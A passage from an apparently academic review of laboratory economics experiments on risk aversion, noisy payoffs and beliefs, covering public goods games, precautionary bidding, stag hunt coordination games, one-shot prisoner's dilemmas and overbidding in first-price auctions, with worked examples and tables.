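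A larger shift had no effect. People who earned 6 points for a right guess and 2 for a wrong one did about as well as people who lost 2 for a right guess and 6 for a wrong one, and both groups did worse than those in the earlier conditions with losses. This result is hard to explain with models that put concave utility inside a logit rule. Because utility is steeper at lower payoffs, these models predict the most accurate choices from the people who lost 2 or 6 points.

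One of Erev and colleagues' models can account for the whole pattern. In it, people sometimes choose whichever option has led to losses less often, which helps when only wrong guesses lose points, but not when every payoff is a gain or every payoff is a loss. The model also divides the difference between the options' average past payoffs by a measure of how much payoffs vary, much like the rule that divides the payoff gap by σ. It therefore includes the payoff variability effect without any aversion to variance.

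### Noise in public goods games

More recent experiments add random variation to the payoffs in public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared project. Contributing costs the individual money but benefits the group. With fixed payoffs, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline, so if players learn more slowly, contributions should stay high for longer.

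In Vesely and Wengström's (2025) *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, 160 people played in groups of four for ten rounds, then for an unannounced second set of ten. Each player had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. In the version without risk, a player earned 1 for each token kept, and each token contributed earned all four group members 0.5 each. In the risky versions, both returns were four times as large with a probability of 25% and zero otherwise. One risky version used a single draw for the whole group, and the other a separate draw for each member.

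Contributions started at about the same level in all three versions. Without risk, they fell by about 0.8 tokens per round over the first ten rounds. With separate draws they did not fall, and with a shared draw they fell by about 0.2 tokens per round, which is not clearly different from zero. Over the whole experiment, people contributed about three tokens more per round with risk than without it.

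Vesely and Wengström designed the experiment to test whether people contribute in order to share risk. With separate draws, a member with bad luck still benefits from contributions that pay off for luckier members.

In one example, when everyone contributes 15 tokens and only one member is lucky, the other three still earn 30 tokens each from that member's contribution. A shared draw offers no such insurance, so risk-averse people should contribute more with separate draws. But the difference in contributions between the two risky versions was small and not statistically significant.

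Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the higher contributions with a shared draw either. The shared draw multiplies every payoff by four or by zero, so it does not change which choice a player with CRRA utility prefers. Slow learning is a more natural explanation. In about three rounds out of four, the whole group earned nothing whatever anyone did, and roughly half of all groups would see no more than two paying rounds in the first ten, so players rarely experienced the cost of contributing. Vesely and Wengström also point to a one-shot experiment by Bilancini and colleagues, in which risk had no effect on contributions. The first round of Vesely and Wengström's experiment shows no effect either, as one would expect if risk works through learning.

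Smaller amounts of noise have less effect. In *Cooperation in a risky world*, Théroude and Zylbersztejn (2017) had 212 students play in groups of four, and replaced a fixed return of 0.4 per contributed token with an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5. Only the shared project was risky, so risk-averse people had a reason to contribute less, but they did not. Contributions declined as usual, and a draw shared by the whole group raised them only in the early rounds. The noise never obscured the loss from contributing, because a contributed token always returned less to its owner than the 1 it was worth if kept.

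Risk aversion may matter more when the two options differ more in risk. In Vesely and Wengström's review of earlier studies, people usually contributed the same amount or less when only the shared project was risky. Gangadharan and Nemes also found that people contributed more when only the private option was risky. Slow learning alone would not predict this shift towards the safe option.

### Why bidders may shy away from a risky object

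Risk aversion leads to a more specific prediction in auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Risk aversion usually raises bids, because bidding more reduces the chance of losing. Eső and White (2001), in *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions*, show that risk in the object's value lowers bids, and can lower them by more than the risk premium, the amount that compensates a bidder for the risk.

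Suppose a bidder values an object at v, bids b and wins with probability G(b). Setting the utility of losing to zero, the bidder maximises G(b)u(v − b). At the best bid,

G′(b)/G(b) = u′(v − b)/u(v − b).

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of winning from a slightly higher bid. The right side is the utility lost by paying slightly more, relative to the utility of winning. If the value is risky, expected utility and expected marginal utility replace u and u′.

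Suppose a bidder with square-root utility would gain €4 by winning, which gives a utility of 2 and a marginal utility of 0.25. Then suppose the object's value rises or falls by €3 with equal probability. If the bidder pays 56 cents less, the gain is €7.56 or €1.56, and expected utility is 2 again. But expected marginal utility is now 0.29, because an extra euro adds a lot of utility when the gain is only €1.56. Winning is worth the same as before, but paying more now reduces expected utility by a larger amount, so the bidder wants to reduce the bid further.

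Economists call a person prudent if risk raises their expected marginal utility in this way. The extra reduction requires a stronger condition, decreasing absolute risk aversion, which means that people mind a given risk less as they become richer. CRRA utility has this property. Bidders with CARA utility are prudent but lack it. Their marginal utility equals 1 − ru, so restoring their expected utility also restores their expected marginal utility, and their bids fall by exactly the risk premium. Eső and White prove that, in equilibrium, bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion are better off when the object is risky, because their rivals bid less too.

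The size of the effect is easiest to see if the chance of winning is proportional to the bid. A bidder with square-root utility then bids €8.00 for a sure €12. An object worth €12 plus or minus €3 has a certainty equivalent of €11.81, only 19 cents less. The same bidder would bid €7.87 for a sure €11.81, but only €7.28 for the risky object.

### The bidding experiment

In *An Experimental Test of Precautionary Bidding*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2010) made the same comparison with 75 students in Munich. The students first stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of eleven lotteries, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. After a training stage, they bid in twelve first-price auctions in groups of three, with €10 each to spend. Without knowing it, each student bid for two of the earlier lotteries and for two sure amounts equal to the prices they had stated for those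 lotteries.

In 109 of the 150 comparisons, students bid less for the lottery than for the sure amount, and in 35 they bid more. They reduced their bids by about 15 cents per euro of value for sure objects, and by another 18 cents per euro for risky ones.

Slow learning from noisy payoffs cannot explain this gap, because students received no feedback on the twelve auctions until the end, and the experimenters drew no lottery outcomes before then, even for the training stage. Symmetric noise in bidding would not explain the gap either, because such noise would raise bids as often as it lowered them.

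Students might have overstated their selling prices, which would make the sure amounts too generous. Kocher and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 75 new students, who chose between each lottery and a list of sure amounts instead of naming a price. The extra reduction was larger, at 28 cents per euro.

Loss aversion explains part of the effect. The auctions described risky objects as a value plus or minus some amount, which may have made the lower outcome feel like a loss. In the second experiment, the extra reduction was about 8 cents per euro larger for students who turned down more gambles with possible losses, but still about 24 cents for the others. The journal version, *An experimental study of precautionary bidding* (2015), also reports strong evidence for precautionary bidding.

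The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is larger than predicted. For a lottery worth €6.70 plus or minus €4, the average selling price in the first experiment was €6.03. A CRRA coefficient of 1.4 gives almost the same value if utility depends on the €10 endowment plus any gains. In equilibrium, bidders with this coefficient would bid about 34 cents less for the lottery than for the equivalent sure amount, unless their values were near the ends of the possible range. The fitted results imply a gap of about €1.06, three times as large. Students may have ignored the €10 when judging the risk, which would make the same lottery seem riskier. Kocher and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, citing an investment experiment in which people's willingness to take risks depended on their wealth within the experiment but not on their wealth outside it.

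## Safe and risky actions in coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas

In the bidding experiment, students knew the odds of each lottery. In a coordination game, where players do best by matching each other's choice, the risky action pays off only if others take it too, so its odds depend on what players expect each other to do. Players who choose the safe action may dislike risk, or they may doubt that the others will take the risky one.

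### The stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 8, 8 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, because neither player gains by switching alone if both choose Stag or if both choose Hare. Both players earn more in the Stag equilibrium, which makes it payoff dominant. But Stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other player is more than 80% likely to choose it.

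Harsanyi and Selten proposed another criterion, risk dominance. In a game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Hare is risk dominant here because it pays 8, while Stag would pay 5 on average. If Hare paid only 4, Stag would be risk dominant. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) also uses a graded measure, the basin of attraction of Stag. This is the highest probability of the other player choosing Hare at which Stag is still the best choice. It is 20% when Hare pays 8 and 60% when Hare pays 4.

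The calculations above compare only average payoffs, so risk dominance does not require anyone to be risk-averse, despite its name. When *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) describes Stag as less risky in games with a larger basin, "risky" refers to the range of beliefs that justify choosing it.

Risk-averse players need to be more confident that the other player will choose Stag before they choose it themselves. With square-root utility, the required probability rises from 80% to 89% when Hare pays 8, and from 40% to 63% when Hare pays 4. When Hare pays 4, this increase makes Hare risk dominant. A player who expects Stag with probability 60% would then choose Stag if risk neutral and Hare if risk averse, but a risk-neutral player who expects Stag with probability 35% would also choose Hare. In Game 4, experience could have corrected mistaken beliefs, but in a stag hunt,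 pessimism can be self-fulfilling because players who expect Hare choose it themselves.

### The cost of a wrong choice

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization incentives and coordination failure in laboratory stag hunt games*, compared three games that differed in how much a wrong choice cost. In each game, Stag had the higher expected payoff only if the partner's chance of choosing it was above 80%. Groups of eight played one of the games for 75 rounds, with randomly changing partners. The percentages below come from Dal Bó and colleagues, who pooled data from eight stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects.

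| Cost of a wrong choice | Stag pays, against Stag or Hare | Hare pays, against Stag or Hare | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 or 0 | 35 or 40 | 53% | 31% |
| Medium | 45 or 0 | 40 or 20 | 70% | 55% |
| Low | 45 or 0 | 42 or 12 | 75% | 71% |

(The last row includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.)

If a player expects 60% of the others to choose Stag, Hare's expected payoff is higher by 10 points in the first game, 5 in the second and 3 in the third. Players chose Stag less often when Hare's advantage was larger, as a logit rule with the same precision in all three games predicts.

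The rule does not explain why most people began with Stag. In round 1 of the medium-cost game, 70% chose Stag. At that frequency, Stag averaged 31.5 points and Hare 34, so most people chose the action with the lower average payoff and the higher variance. Risk aversion cannot explain this, and neither can symmetric noise if beliefs are correct. If everyone plays alike, the frequency of Stag in a risk-neutral QRE of any of these games cannot be between 50% and 80%, because Hare would then have the higher average payoff and players would choose it more than half the time. Square-root utility widens the excluded range to between 50% and about 90%.

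Players may have been too optimistic about each other. They may also have given up some money early on to encourage others to play Stag, since the same eight people stayed together for 75 rounds. Dal Bó and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in the pooled data. Among games with a basin of 20%, Stag was more common in experiments where the same pairs could expect to meet more often.

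The three games also differ in how much Hare's payoff varies. Its two payoffs are 5 points apart in the high-cost game, 20 in the medium-cost game and 30 in the low-cost game, while Stag's are always 45 apart. Dubois and colleagues, in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, ran games that separate the effect of this variation from the effect of the cost of a wrong choice. Raising the cost did not change how often people chose each action when the ratio between the two payoff ranges stayed the same. When the cost stayed the same, narrowing Hare's payoff range relative to Stag's led people to choose Hare much more often.

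This looks like risk aversion, but concave utility can predict the opposite. One example is a game in which Stag pays 45 or 25 and Hare pays 42 or 37. A wrong choice loses the same amount as in the low-cost game, and a risk-neutral player still needs an 80% chance that the other player chooses Stag. Hare's payoff range is a quarter of Stag's, compared with two-thirds in the low-cost game. Yet a player with CARA utility and r = 0.02 needs only an 84% chance of Stag, compared with 89% in the low-cost game, because the worst outcomes are less extreme. At any given belief, a variance penalty also counts less against Stag in the new game.

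People may instead care about how much they gain by coordinating. In the low-cost game, each player earns 33 more points when both choose Stag than when both choose Hare, compared with only 8 more in the new game. An experimenter who holds the cost of a wrong choice and the required belief fixed cannot change the ratio of the ranges without also changing this gain, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

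*Playing safe in coordination games* (Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, 2003) provides some evidence against the second explanation. The experiment varied risk dominance and the level of payoff dominance separately, and only risk dominance significantly affected play. In the pooled data, 69% of people chose Stag in round 1 of games with a basin of 50%, and 90% did so by round 8. Nearly all the people who played these games were in this experiment. In one of the games with a basin of 25%, the share choosing Stag fell from 47% to 20%. The history players had observed also affected their choices, as it should if they were learning what to expect from each other.

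### Sixteen games at once

Most of the pooled experiments used games in which Hare was risk dominant. To cover a wider range, Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 people play 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. Each player earned 90 points if both chose Stag and 60 if both chose Hare. The table shows the four games in which a player who chose Hare earned 45 points if the other chose Stag.

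| Stag pays, against Hare | Basin of Stag | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 30 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 20 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 47% | 43% | 19% |

People chose Stag more often when its basin of attraction was larger, and this pattern grew stronger with experience. But in the third game, most people were choosing Hare by the end even though Stag is risk dominant, so risk dominance did not determine the outcome.

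The clearest evidence of risk aversion would be a majority choosing Hare when Stag had the higher average payoff, given how often people actually chose Stag. This did not happen in round 1 or round 15 of any of the 16 games. In round 1 of two games, most people made the opposite mistake and chose Stag when Hare paid more on average. Risk aversion is not needed to explain these frequencies, although they do not rule out a mild degree of it.

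Another 70 people played the same games with each point worth a 1% chance of winning $35, a payment method meant to make them risk neutral. Their choices differed significantly from the first group's in three games in round 1 but in none in round 15. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk attitudes did not drive behaviour.

That conclusion depends on whether the test could have detected risk aversion. Because Hare is itself risky in these games, square-root utility would raise the required chance of Stag by at most ten percentage points. A shift of that size could still matter, since in the table, reducing the basin from 60% to 53% went with a fall in Stag from 80% to 40% by round 15. But each payment method had only four sessions, and sessions sometimes differed widely. In one game, Stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Paying in lottery tickets may also fail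 to remove risk aversion, as the Ochs data suggested.

Another comparison gives stronger evidence that expectations matter. In one of the 16 games, which has a basin of 38%, only 20% of people chose Stag by round 15. When Dal Bó and colleagues had a new group play that game on its own, Stag choices rose to high levels with experience. The payoffs were the same, so a fixed attitude to risk cannot explain the difference.

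### Comparing coordination games with lotteries

*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) measured how much guaranteed money people would accept instead of depending on others. In groups of 4, 7 or 10, people chose repeatedly between a safe amount, from €1.50 to €15, and a risky option that paid €15 if enough group members chose it and nothing otherwise. The same people also chose between safe amounts and a two-thirds chance of €15. They received no feedback until the end, so they could not learn from each other's choices.

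About 90% of people chose the risky option when the safe amount was low and switched at most once as it rose. For groups of four in Frankfurt, the average switching point was about €8.30 for the lottery, which had an expected value of €10. This corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of about 0.31, the same value that Goeree and colleagues estimated from the lottery task based on Game 4.

With that coefficient, the switching points in the coordination games imply what chance the average player gave to enough others joining. The next table compares these chances with approximate actual ones, calculated from how often people in Frankfurt chose the risky option.

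| Others who must join | Switching point | Implied chance, risk neutral | Implied chance, r = 0.31 | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | €10.00 | 67% | 76% | 88% |
| At least two of three | €7.40 | 49% | 61% | 49% |
| All three | €5.60 | 38% | 51% | 12% |

People accepted smaller safe amounts when coordination was harder, but this need not reflect greater risk aversion. They were far too optimistic in the hardest game, where someone with an r of 0.31 and accurate beliefs would have switched to the safe option at a much lower amount. Heinemann and colleagues likewise found that most people underestimated the chance of success when only a third of the others had to join, and overestimated it when two-thirds or all of them had to.

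Individual risk attitudes predicted behaviour in this experiment. A person who required €1.50 more to give up the lottery required about 85 cents more to give up the risky action in the coordination games. The relationship was statistically significant in Frankfurt, Barcelona and Cologne. The lottery and the games appeared as nearly identical lists, so the relationship may partly reflect a tendency to switch near the middle of each list.

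Heinemann and colleagues also compared play with the "global game" solution, which generalises risk dominance to larger groups. In this solution, a player treats every possible share of others joining as equally likely. A risk-neutral player in a group of four would then switch at €11.25, €7.50 and €3.75 in the three games. People were more cautious than that in the easiest game and bolder in the hardest. In the published version (2009), Heinemann and colleagues conclude that the solution is good advice for real players, given how others behave.

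In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay, Heinemann and colleagues (2022) point out a limitation of this method. The safe amount is part of the game, so changing it also changes what other players are likely to do. They instead asked people how much money they would accept in place of playing a game, without letting the answer affect the game's payoffs. They asked the same question about lotteries with the same prizes, some with known odds and some with unknown odds.

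They used the answers to separate a dislike of depending on other people from pessimism about the outcome. The median participant neither liked nor disliked depending on others. Most people were pessimistic in a stag hunt but optimistic in a market-entry game, where players do better by making different choices. A general dislike of strategic uncertainty would instead have lowered the value participants placed on both games.

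Earlier evidence is mixed on whether people dislike strategic uncertainty. Bruttel and colleagues cite an experiment by Greiner in which people gave up substantial amounts to avoid depending on a partner, even though they expected the partner to treat them well. They also cite an experiment by Ivanov in which 32% of subjects liked strategic uncertainty and 22% disliked it.

### Do risk attitudes predict who plays safe?

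Most studies that measure each person's risk attitude separately find that it predicts stag hunt choices poorly or not at all. Neumann and Vogt (2009), in *Do Players' Beliefs or Risk Attitudes Determine The Equilibrium Selections in 2x2 Coordination Games?*, measured subjects' risk attitudes with lottery choices and paid them for accurately predicting their opponent's choice. Subjects chose best responses to their stated beliefs, and their risk attitudes did not explain their choices. Kos (2012), in *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game*, tried several common measures of risk attitude in a pilot study, and none explained first-round play.

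By contrast, in *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* (2017), risk-averse people chose the riskier action less often than risk-loving people did over a series of games. Together with the results of Heinemann and colleagues, this suggests that risk attitudes may have an effect that a single choice is unlikely to reveal.

In the first stag hunt, risk-neutral players choose Stag if they think the other player is more than 80% likely to choose it. Players with square-root utility need more than 89%, so the two types choose differently only when their beliefs fall between 80% and 89%. If beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about 20% of the risk-neutral players and 11% of the square-root players would choose Stag. An experimenter would need more than 200 people of each type for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even with a perfect measure of risk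 attitude. A small experiment that finds no relationship between risk attitude and choice is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Buyukboyaci (2014), in *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game*, found that telling players about their opponent's risk attitude also affected how likely they were to choose the risky action. Risk aversion can therefore reduce coordination on Stag through beliefs, because even a risk-neutral player has reason to choose Hare against someone who seems likely to choose it.

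Measuring risk attitudes before a game may also change how people play it. In *How Sensitive is Strategy Selection in Coordination Games?*, Berninghaus, Todorova and Vogt found that people chose the risk-dominant action more often if they had first reported their attitude to risk. *A Simple Questionnaire Can Change Everything*, by Todorova, Berninghaus and Vogt, attributes the change to greater risk aversion, because people's beliefs stayed the same. If so, a person's risk attitude is less stable than a model with a fixed r assumes, and the order of tasks could affect any correlation between the measured attitude and play.

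Results for other personal traits are mixed. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2010) found in *Patience, cognitive skill and coordination in the repeated stag hunt* that cognitive ability was unrelated to play. In their published 2013 article, they report that pairs with greater average patience coordinated on Stag more often over ten rounds, although an individual's own patience did not predict this.

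Some safe choices may be random errors. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half the subjects chose an action that was both payoff dominant and risk dominant. The paper explains this with a modified version of risk dominance, but people choosing at random would also split evenly between two actions.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

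In research on the prisoner's dilemma, "risk" also means the amount a player loses by cooperating when the other player defects. In the fixed-payoff game from the previous section, this risk is 7 cents, because the cooperator gets 0.5 cents instead of the 7.5 cents from defecting too. The temptation to defect is the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. It is also 7 cents in this game, because the defector gets 17.5 cents instead of 10.5.

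Defecting always pays more in the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation must come from error or from motives other than money, not from a player's beliefs or attitude to risk. In the stag hunt, however, a player who only wants money may sensibly choose either action.

Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2020), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, independently varied risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation in games that people played once. Temptation had the largest effect. It reduced cooperation directly and made people expect less cooperation from their opponents. The gain from mutual cooperation had a smaller effect, through these expectations, and risk had no significant effect. In both studies of a 2021 working paper by Gächter, Lee and colleagues, temptation again reduced cooperation and risk had no significant effect, including among participants who were not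 students.

Risk aversion combined with random error would instead predict that changes in risk affect choices more than equal changes in temptation, unless players expected most opponents to cooperate. With square-root utility, the 7-cent loss from cooperating with a defector lowers utility by about 2.0 units, while the 7-cent gain from defecting against a cooperator raises it by only 0.9.

A player who gets some satisfaction from mutual cooperation could respond more to temptation than to risk without being risk-averse. Suppose this satisfaction is worth 10 cents, so that mutual cooperation is worth 20.5. The game is then a stag hunt for this player, who should cooperate if the other player's chance of cooperating is above 70%. Raising the temptation by 2 cents increases this threshold to 88%, while raising the risk by the same amount increases it only to 75%. Temptation matters more because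 the player gains only 3 cents by cooperating with a cooperator, and an extra 2 cents of temptation removes most of that gain. This result depends on the assumed value of 10 cents. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes knowledge of how payoffs affect cooperation as incomplete.

Repeated play with the same partner can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that people who chose Stag in a simple stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that these people are less affected by strategic uncertainty. But people who generally expect others to cooperate would also make both choices, whatever their attitude to risk.

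## Overbidding in auctions and contests

In a coordination game, pessimism about other players can lead to the same choice as risk aversion. Auctions allow a sharper test, because theory predicts exactly how much a given degree of risk aversion raises bids. In laboratory first-price auctions, people usually bid more than risk-neutral theory predicts. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether this overbidding comes from risk aversion, random error or mistaken beliefs about the chance of winning.

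### The predicted bids

Suppose n people bid in a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. Each bidder knows the amount v that the object is worth to them, but knows only that every value from $0 to $10 is equally likely for each of the others.

If each rival bids a fixed share of their value, a bid of b beats any one of them with a probability proportional to b. It beats all n − 1 of them with a probability proportional to b^(n−1). Losers pay nothing, so a bidder with CRRA utility maximises

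b^(n−1) × (v − b)^(1−r).

At the best bid, (n − 1)/b = (1 − r)/(v − b), which gives

b = (n − 1)v/(n − r).

This is again a fixed share of value, so if everyone follows the formula, nobody gains by bidding differently. A risk-neutral person bids (n − 1)/n of their value. An r of 0.5 raises the bid from 50% to 67% of value with two bidders, and from 75% to 86% with four.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-price Auctions*, attribute overbidding to risk aversion. In their early experiments, winning bids were significantly higher than the risk-neutral prediction. Winners also differed in the share of their value that they bid, which should not happen if everyone has the same r. They therefore gave each bidder a separate r. With each bidder's own r, the formula still holds for bids up to the most a risk-neutral person would ever bid.

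### What overbidding costs

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that researchers should judge bids by the expected payoff they sacrifice, not by their distance from the predicted bid. In the auction above, suppose there are two bidders, one with a value of $6 and a rival who bids half of their own value:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain from winning | Expected payoff |
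|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 40% | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| $3.00 | 60% | $3.00 | $1.80 |
| $3.50 | 70% | $2.50 | $1.75 |
| $4.00 | 80% | $2.00 | $1.60 |

The risk-neutral bid is $3, while a bidder with square-root utility bids $4. Bidding $4 instead of $3 lowers the expected payoff by only 20 cents, and bidding $3.50 lowers it by 5 cents. Harrison concluded that losses of this kind were too small to justify rejecting the risk-neutral model. A person with so little to lose might not bother to find the best bid.

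But carelessness does not explain why people bid too high rather than too low. Bids of $2 and $4 both cost the bidder 20 cents, so a careless bidder should make them equally often. Daniel Friedman made this objection in 1992. With four bidders, careless bids should be too low more often than too high, because a bidder with a value of $5 loses about 2.0 cents by bidding 50 cents too much and about 1.4 cents by bidding 50 cents too little.

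Cox and colleagues objected that Harrison reported only median losses. A bidder with a middling value seldom wins against several rivals, so almost any bid costs them little. In the four-bidder auction, bidding as if r were 0.5 costs a bidder about 2 cents at a value of $5 but 15 cents at a value of $8. They also argued that expected-utility theory gives no meaning to the size of a difference in utility, so nobody can call such a loss small. This argument is weaker here because Harrison was defending the risk-neutral model, in which lost utility is lost money.

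They also calculated that subjects in one series of experiments earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, when risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $48.42. Much of this difference probably comes from everyone overbidding at once, which transfers money to the seller. In the two-bidder example, if both people bid two-thirds of their value instead of half, each loses an average of 56 cents per auction. Someone who went back to bidding half while the rival did not would recover only 14 cents, so the incentive for any one person to stop overbidding is much weaker than the total loss suggests.

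### Raising the stakes

Raising the stakes did not reduce overbidding in Smith and Walker's (1993) *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, which is evidence against the idea that people overbid because little money is at stake. The experiment multiplied the usual payoffs by 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20, so that a risk-neutral subject could earn up to $250. As payoffs increased, the share of value that people bid rose slightly but not significantly, and bids became significantly less scattered.

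A model with both risk aversion and noise predicts this result. Multiplying every payoff by 20 leaves a CRRA bidder's best bid unchanged. With square-root utility, it also makes the expected utility lost from any other bid about 4.5 times as large, so bids fall closer to the best one. A risk-neutral model with noise also predicts less scatter, but around the lower, risk-neutral bid.

The experiment makes it hard to attribute overbidding to low stakes, but it does not show that risk aversion is the cause. Bidders who underestimate their chance of winning should also overbid by the same proportion at any stakes.

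### Changing the cost of errors

*Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports an experiment designed around the payoff argument. Two people bid in whole dollars, and a coin toss settled ties. The experiment had two versions, each with a different set of six equally likely values. In both, the equilibrium bids for risk-neutral bidders were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars, from the lowest value to the highest.

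| Possible values, in dollars | Cost of bidding $1 too much | Cost of bidding $1 too little |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 11 | 25 cents | 8 cents |
| 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 | 8 cents | 25 cents |

If the rival bids as predicted, bidding $1 too high lowers the average payoff by $0.25, and bidding $1 too low lowers it by about $0.08, for every positive value except the highest. For example, a bid of $3 beats a rival who bids $0, $1 or $2 and ties with one who bids $3, so it wins 7 times in 12. For someone with a value of $6, that bid earns $1.75 on average, compared with $1.50 for a bid of $4 and $1.67 for a bid of $2.

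Against such a rival, a risk-neutral person who makes random errors should mostly underbid in the first version and overbid in the second. People overbid in both versions, but more in the second, where overbidding cost little. Random errors can therefore explain the difference between the versions but not the overbidding in the first, which risk aversion can explain. With square-root utility, the best bid against the same rival is $4 for a value of $6 and $5 for a value of $8, a dollar more than the risk-neutral bid in each case.

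Goeree and colleagues estimated noise and risk aversion together and found an r of about 0.52, close to their estimates from matching-pennies games. The model closely matched the whole distribution of bids, and the estimates were consistent across the two versions. A model in which people get extra satisfaction from winning fitted reasonably well, but significantly worse than the one with risk aversion.

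Another rival model fitted just as well. Suppose a risk-neutral bidder treats a probability p of winning as p², so an even chance counts as one in four. This bidder maximises p²(v − b). A square-root bidder who perceives probabilities correctly maximises p√(v − b), which leads to the same bid. In general, replacing p with p^β has the same effect on bids as an r of 1 − 1/β. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations using bids from this auction alone, however many they collect.

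### Beliefs about the chance of winning

In *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, Armantier and Treich (2006) addressed this problem by asking bidders for their beliefs. Eighty people played the first version of the auction for 15 rounds. In each round they chose a bid for every possible value, then predicted how often various bids would win, with a $4 prize for the more accurate of two people. Half the participants then saw how their predictions compared with the actual chances, which the experimenters calculated from the bids of other people in the room.

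Without this feedback, people greatly underestimated their chances of winning. They thought a $3 bid would win about 20% of the time and a $5 bid about 45%, when the true figures were 47% and 74%. They overbid throughout, but their bids were only slightly above what would have been best for a risk-neutral person with the same beliefs.

With feedback, people first corrected their predictions and then lowered their bids. By the last three rounds, overbidding had almost disappeared:

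| Last three rounds | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid for a value of $11 (risk-neutral bid: $5) | $6.57 | $5.29 |
| Share making the risk-neutral bid for a value of $6 | 13% | 88% |
| Share making the risk-neutral bid for every value | 4% | 42% |

When Armantier and Treich ignored the stated beliefs, as earlier researchers had to, they estimated an r of 0.61 for the group without feedback. Adding risk aversion to the model improved the log-likelihood from −5,017 to −2,856. But r fell to about 0.25 when they used each person's stated beliefs, and its average fell to just under 0.2 in the last five rounds when they also allowed people to differ. Even then, they could reject risk neutrality. People who were more risk-averse also tended to be more pessimistic, so an estimate of r that ignores beliefs would reflect both tendencies.

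People could still have been risk averse even though overbidding nearly disappeared. Because bids were in whole dollars, anyone with correct beliefs and an r below about 0.30 should make the risk-neutral bids if the rival also makes them. An r of 0.31, the estimate from the lottery task based on Game 4, would make almost no difference, but an r of 0.52 would still raise the best bid for several values. Pessimism therefore probably explains much of the risk aversion in the earlier auction estimates.

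Experimenters can also separate these explanations by using a computer opponent. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022) varied the highest bid that the computer could make. If the computer is equally likely to bid any amount from zero up to this ceiling, a bid of b wins with probability b divided by the ceiling. A bidder with CRRA utility should then bid v/(2 − r) for any ceiling above that bid. Someone who overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones should respond to the ceiling, because it determines whether their chances of winning are small or large.

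Haruvy and colleagues found evidence for both risk aversion and this kind of probability weighting, but even after allowing for noise, they found that many choices contradicted the theories. They suggest that bidders' valuations may depend on cues in the auction itself. An r estimated from one auction may therefore predict bids in another poorly, even when the opponent is a machine and the chance of winning is easy to calculate.

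### The same people in other tasks

If overbidding comes from a stable dislike of risk, the people who bid highest should also be the most cautious in other tasks. Isaac and James (2000) tested this by having the same people bid in auctions and state selling prices for lotteries. In the selling task, each person names the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The person sells at the drawn price if it is at least the price they named, and otherwise plays the lottery. Naming their true minimum is the best strategy, and a risk-averse person's minimum should be below the lottery's average payoff.

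Most people looked risk-averse in the auction and risk-seeking in the selling task, while a smaller group showed the reverse pattern. The ranking of people from most to least risk-averse also did not carry over from one task to the other. Random error could change the ranking, but it would not by itself make most people look risk-averse in one task and risk-seeking in the other, so at least one of the tasks must be measuring something besides risk aversion.

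Perhaps some people tend to name high numbers. A high number looks risk-averse in the auction, where it is a bid, and risk-seeking in the selling task, where it is an asking price. A tendency to name low numbers would produce the opposite pattern, as in the smaller group. However, selling prices do not always look risk-seeking. In Kocher and colleagues' bidding experiment, the average price for one lottery was about 10% below its expected payoff.

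In *First Price Auctions, Lotteries, And Risk Preferences Across Institutions*, Engel replaced the selling task with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, much like the task that accompanied Game 4. Thirty-two students made these choices and then bid in 30 auctions in groups of four. The average r from the auctions was 0.63. The average point at which they switched to the riskier lottery implied an r between 0.41 and 0.68. Students who were more risk-averse in the lottery task also tended to be more risk-averse in the auctions.

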